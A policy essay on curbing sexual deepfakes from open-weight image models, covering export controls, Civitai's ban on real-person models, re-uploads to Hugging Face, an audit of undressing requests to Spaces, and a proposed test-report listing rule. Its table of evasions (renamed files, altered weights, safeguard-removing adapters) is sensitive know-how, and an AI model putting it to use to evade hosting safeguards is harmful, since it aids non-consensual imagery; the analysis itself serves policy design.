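Export controls restrict what leaves a country or what foreigners may use. In the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still work for open-weight models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

Khawam describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. The same order for an open-weight model would not have stopped people from using copies they had already downloaded.

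The US government can act earlier, while the weights are still private. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it did not control published weights (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and concludes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling published weights. The practical reason, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, is that nobody can contain global distribution after publication.

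Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends tighter controls on advanced processors to slow Chinese developers. Those controls could delay very large language models, but image generators need far less computing power. Stability AI used 150,000 hours of A100 processor time to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, which 256 of those processors could complete in about 24 days.

Governments can also control hosting, but they need a power over foreign technology entering the country, not an export rule. The Just Security article suggests the Commerce Department could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models, as it barred the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024. Sharma writes that the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Either measure could apply to Hugging Face, which has its office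 in New York.

A developer's nationality is a poor guide to how much sexual abuse its model enables. Stable Diffusion and Flux, the main image generators behind the rise in realistic sexual deepfakes, both come from European developers. A ban on hosting Chinese models would have left both online while removing any Chinese model with good safeguards. A rule based on test results would hold every model to the same standard, wherever it was developed.

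China's government has the most direct power over Alibaba and Tencent. Cheung and Wang describe a growing interest there in "tiered governance". One legal scholar has proposed that developers of basic open models only file with a regulator, that frontier models undergo a security assessment, and that the most sensitive models mostly stay private. China has not enacted this proposal, but its Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) to discuss limits on the most advanced models. An ordinary image generator would probably fall into the lowest tier, since the proposals are mainly about national security.

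### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Model-sharing sites are a more promising place to enforce a rule, because a few sites host models from around the world. The best evidence is Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site attributed the ban partly to new regulation in the United States and Europe, and that the ban followed a series of other changes made under pressure from payment companies.

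Those companies could act quickly because Civitai needed them to process its customers' payments. They did not have to test a model, prove a crime or find out where a developer lived. But their pressure was also crude. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Most depicted female celebrities, but at least two depicted Vladimir Putin and could have been used for satire.

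Users had a short time to save the models before they disappeared. Hundreds joined a channel on the chat service Discord, and some shared software for moving files to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. A separate website let people look up a deleted model by its name, old address or fingerprint, and sent them to the new copy. 404 Media used a list of deleted models from two University of Zurich researchers to find more than 5,000 of the copies on Hugging Face.

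Hugging Face bans sexual content made without the subject's explicit consent, but its policy did not explicitly forbid models that imitate real people. Kamachee and colleagues report that it left some models up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* later found that most of the users it had previously identified still seemed to have accounts, though Hugging Face had removed some or all of their content.

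In May 2026 Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms they associate with NCII and CSAM, including "undress", "teen" and "realistic". They found more than 29,000 models, most of them on Civitai, but don't claim that all of these are abusive. "Realistic" could describe almost any generator that imitates photographs, and Civitai still hosts models for lawful adult content. The search would also miss a file called "Test model", a name users chose to disguise many of the models that Civitai had banned. The number of abusive models could therefore be much lower or higher than 29,000, and the search doesn't measure how many people used them.

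### What people ask for on Hugging Face

Neither site seems to have announced a major policy change on these models in 2026, but Hugging Face has come under more pressure. In July the watchdog AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit of the site's "Spaces", small apps that let anyone run a model in a web browser. For the audit, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) also set up their own image-editing Spaces and recorded what people asked for. These apps always returned an error message instead of a picture.

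In one week the apps received 1,081 different requests, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 650) were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in a picture the user had supplied, and 6.7% (about 50) targeted a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise the apps as sexual. That seems too confident, because the apps never worked and disappointed users may have raised the count by trying again with different wording. A language model also classified the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its decisions. It is unclear how many of the people in the pictures were real. Still, even half that share would be high for apps that looked like ordinary photo editors.

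Only 3.6% of the requests involved someone recognisable, whereas Civitai's ban mostly removed models of celebrities and internet personalities. Newer image editors can work from a single photograph, so someone who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate no longer needs an adapter. A ban on adapters that depict real people is therefore becoming less effective, even on a site that enforces it perfectly.

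Hugging Face can control Spaces more easily than downloads because Spaces run on servers and the company can turn them off. In a 30 July letter on the Joint Economic Committee's website (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company how it reviewed Spaces before they became public. She noted that the company had reportedly admitted a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but had said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

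A platform can test an app without monitoring every use of it. A week after Hassan's letter, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space, an app hosted on Hugging Face, can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. The paper presents the prototype as proof that such testing is feasible. Testing apps doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded, but the users of these apps are probably the least skilled and the easiest to deter.

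### How much use moves elsewhere

The 5,000 copies on Hugging Face are about a tenth of the models that Civitai deleted, but this doesn't show that the ban prevented nine-tenths of the abuse. Most importantly, the number of files doesn't measure how often people use them. Both counts are also minimums, volunteers were still uploading files when 404 Media counted them, and other copies may exist in places nobody checked.

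Let *c* be the share of earlier use that involved the copied models, *f* the share of that use that follows them to the new site, and *s* the use that moves to other tools, as a share of the original total. The use that remains after a ban is then

*c* · *f* + *s*

Suppose the copied models accounted for half of all use (*c* = 0.5), 30% of this use followed them to the new site (*f* = 0.3), and another 20% of the original use moved to other tools (*s* = 0.2). The remainder is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.35, so use falls by 65%. But *c* might be 0.9 if volunteers saved the most popular models, and *f* might be 0.8 if most users found the new site. With *s* unchanged, the remainder is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.92, and use falls by only 8%. These numbers are invented, but both examples are compatible with finding 5,000 copies. Nobody seems to have measured *c*, *f* or *s* for Civitai's ban.

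The disguised names probably kept *f* well below 1, since a user had to know about the separate index. Online piracy is a useful comparison here. Besides the study of removed search links, Kamachee and colleagues cite work that found people made more legal purchases when search engines merely ranked piracy sites lower.

The comparison supports the view that obstacles reduce use, but it gives little indication of how much. Suppose removing the links raised a film's legal sales from 100 to 112, and each new sale replaced one pirated copy. Piracy would have fallen by 30% if there had been 40 pirated copies, but by 3% if there had been 400.

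Piracy also has a close lawful substitute, since somebody who cannot find a pirated film can pay for it. But there is no lawful way to get a sexual picture of a classmate who has not agreed to one. Some people would give up, while others would look harder or pay for a nudification app, and the piracy studies cannot show how many would do each.

### How a listing rule would work

Instead of chasing individual files, a law could require large hosts to list an image, video or speech model only if someone has published test results for it. It might work as follows:

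1. The developer uploads the weights with a test report and the fingerprint of the tested file.
2. The host checks that the fingerprint matches and that the report covers every required test.
3. If so, the host lists the model and shows the results on its page. If not, the model stays private.
4. The host repeats a sample of the tests and removes models whose reports turn out to be false.

Hugging Face alone hosts more than 2.9 million models, so the rule could not sensibly cover all of them. But when Kamachee and colleagues applied a cut-off of 10,000 monthly downloads, only ten general-purpose video model families remained. A rule for popular base models might require a few dozen reports a year, and developers who adapt these models could rely on the report for the model they modify.

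A rule that applied only once a model became popular would take effect too late for the biggest releases. At its average rate over roughly its first three weeks, MiniMax H3 would have passed 10,000 downloads in about 15 minutes. The rule could instead depend on how often a developer's earlier models were downloaded, as a testing law could, and give developers without widely downloaded models time to file a report.

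A listing rule has an advantage over a law aimed at developers because it applies equally to Alibaba, Black Forest Labs and an anonymous student. Chinese developers also have a reason to comply. Cheung and Wang quote a director at Zhipu who said that publishing weights can make a company famous and bring in business later, and that the company has to be open to enter the American market. A developer that wants Western users would probably spend a few thousand euros on tests to stay on the site where those users look for models.

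If a developer refused to run the tests, someone else could run them once the weights were available anywhere. The Just Security article, whose author formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, says American government testers evaluated DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, although officials withheld the results for months. The article estimates that $60 million a year would let the testing centre regularly evaluate Chinese models. It covers tests for security and political bias, but tests for NCII would need separate expertise and legal protection.

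People would try to get around the rule, and hosts could answer some attempts better than others.

| Way around the rule | What the host could do | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Upload a banned file under a harmless name | Compare its fingerprint with a shared list | Copies with one weight changed |
| File a false report | Repeat some of the tests | False reports that the host does not sample |
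| Replace the tested file later | Check the fingerprint after every update | Very little |
| Publish a safe base model and a separate adapter that undoes the safeguards | Test popular adapters together with the base model | Rarely used adapters, and those on other sites |
| Move to a site outside the law | Remove links to it | Anyone who knows where to look |

With Civitai's list of fingerprints, Hugging Face could have automatically found exact copies of the deleted models in 2025, whatever their names. Many of the files on Hugging Face were presumably exact copies, because the volunteers' own index used fingerprints to identify the deleted models. The volunteers could then have evaded detection by changing one weight in each file, but this would have made their archive harder to run.

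Moving to another site is the most serious way around the rule. Alibaba runs its own model-sharing site, ModelScope, and people can also exchange files directly. If a strict rule pushed popular models off Hugging Face, ordinary developers would follow them, and so would abusers. Developers would have much less reason to leave if the rule required them only to publish their evaluation results, not to reach a passing score.

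Published results could also help abusers choose a model. Bouchaud and Semenzin found posts on Hugging Face that list the prices of undressing tools and compare how well they preserve a person's face. An official table of success rates might be more reliable than those posts. Hosts could reduce this risk by publishing only broad bands and giving the exact rates to regulators and qualified researchers, but customers would then learn less about how models in the same band differ.
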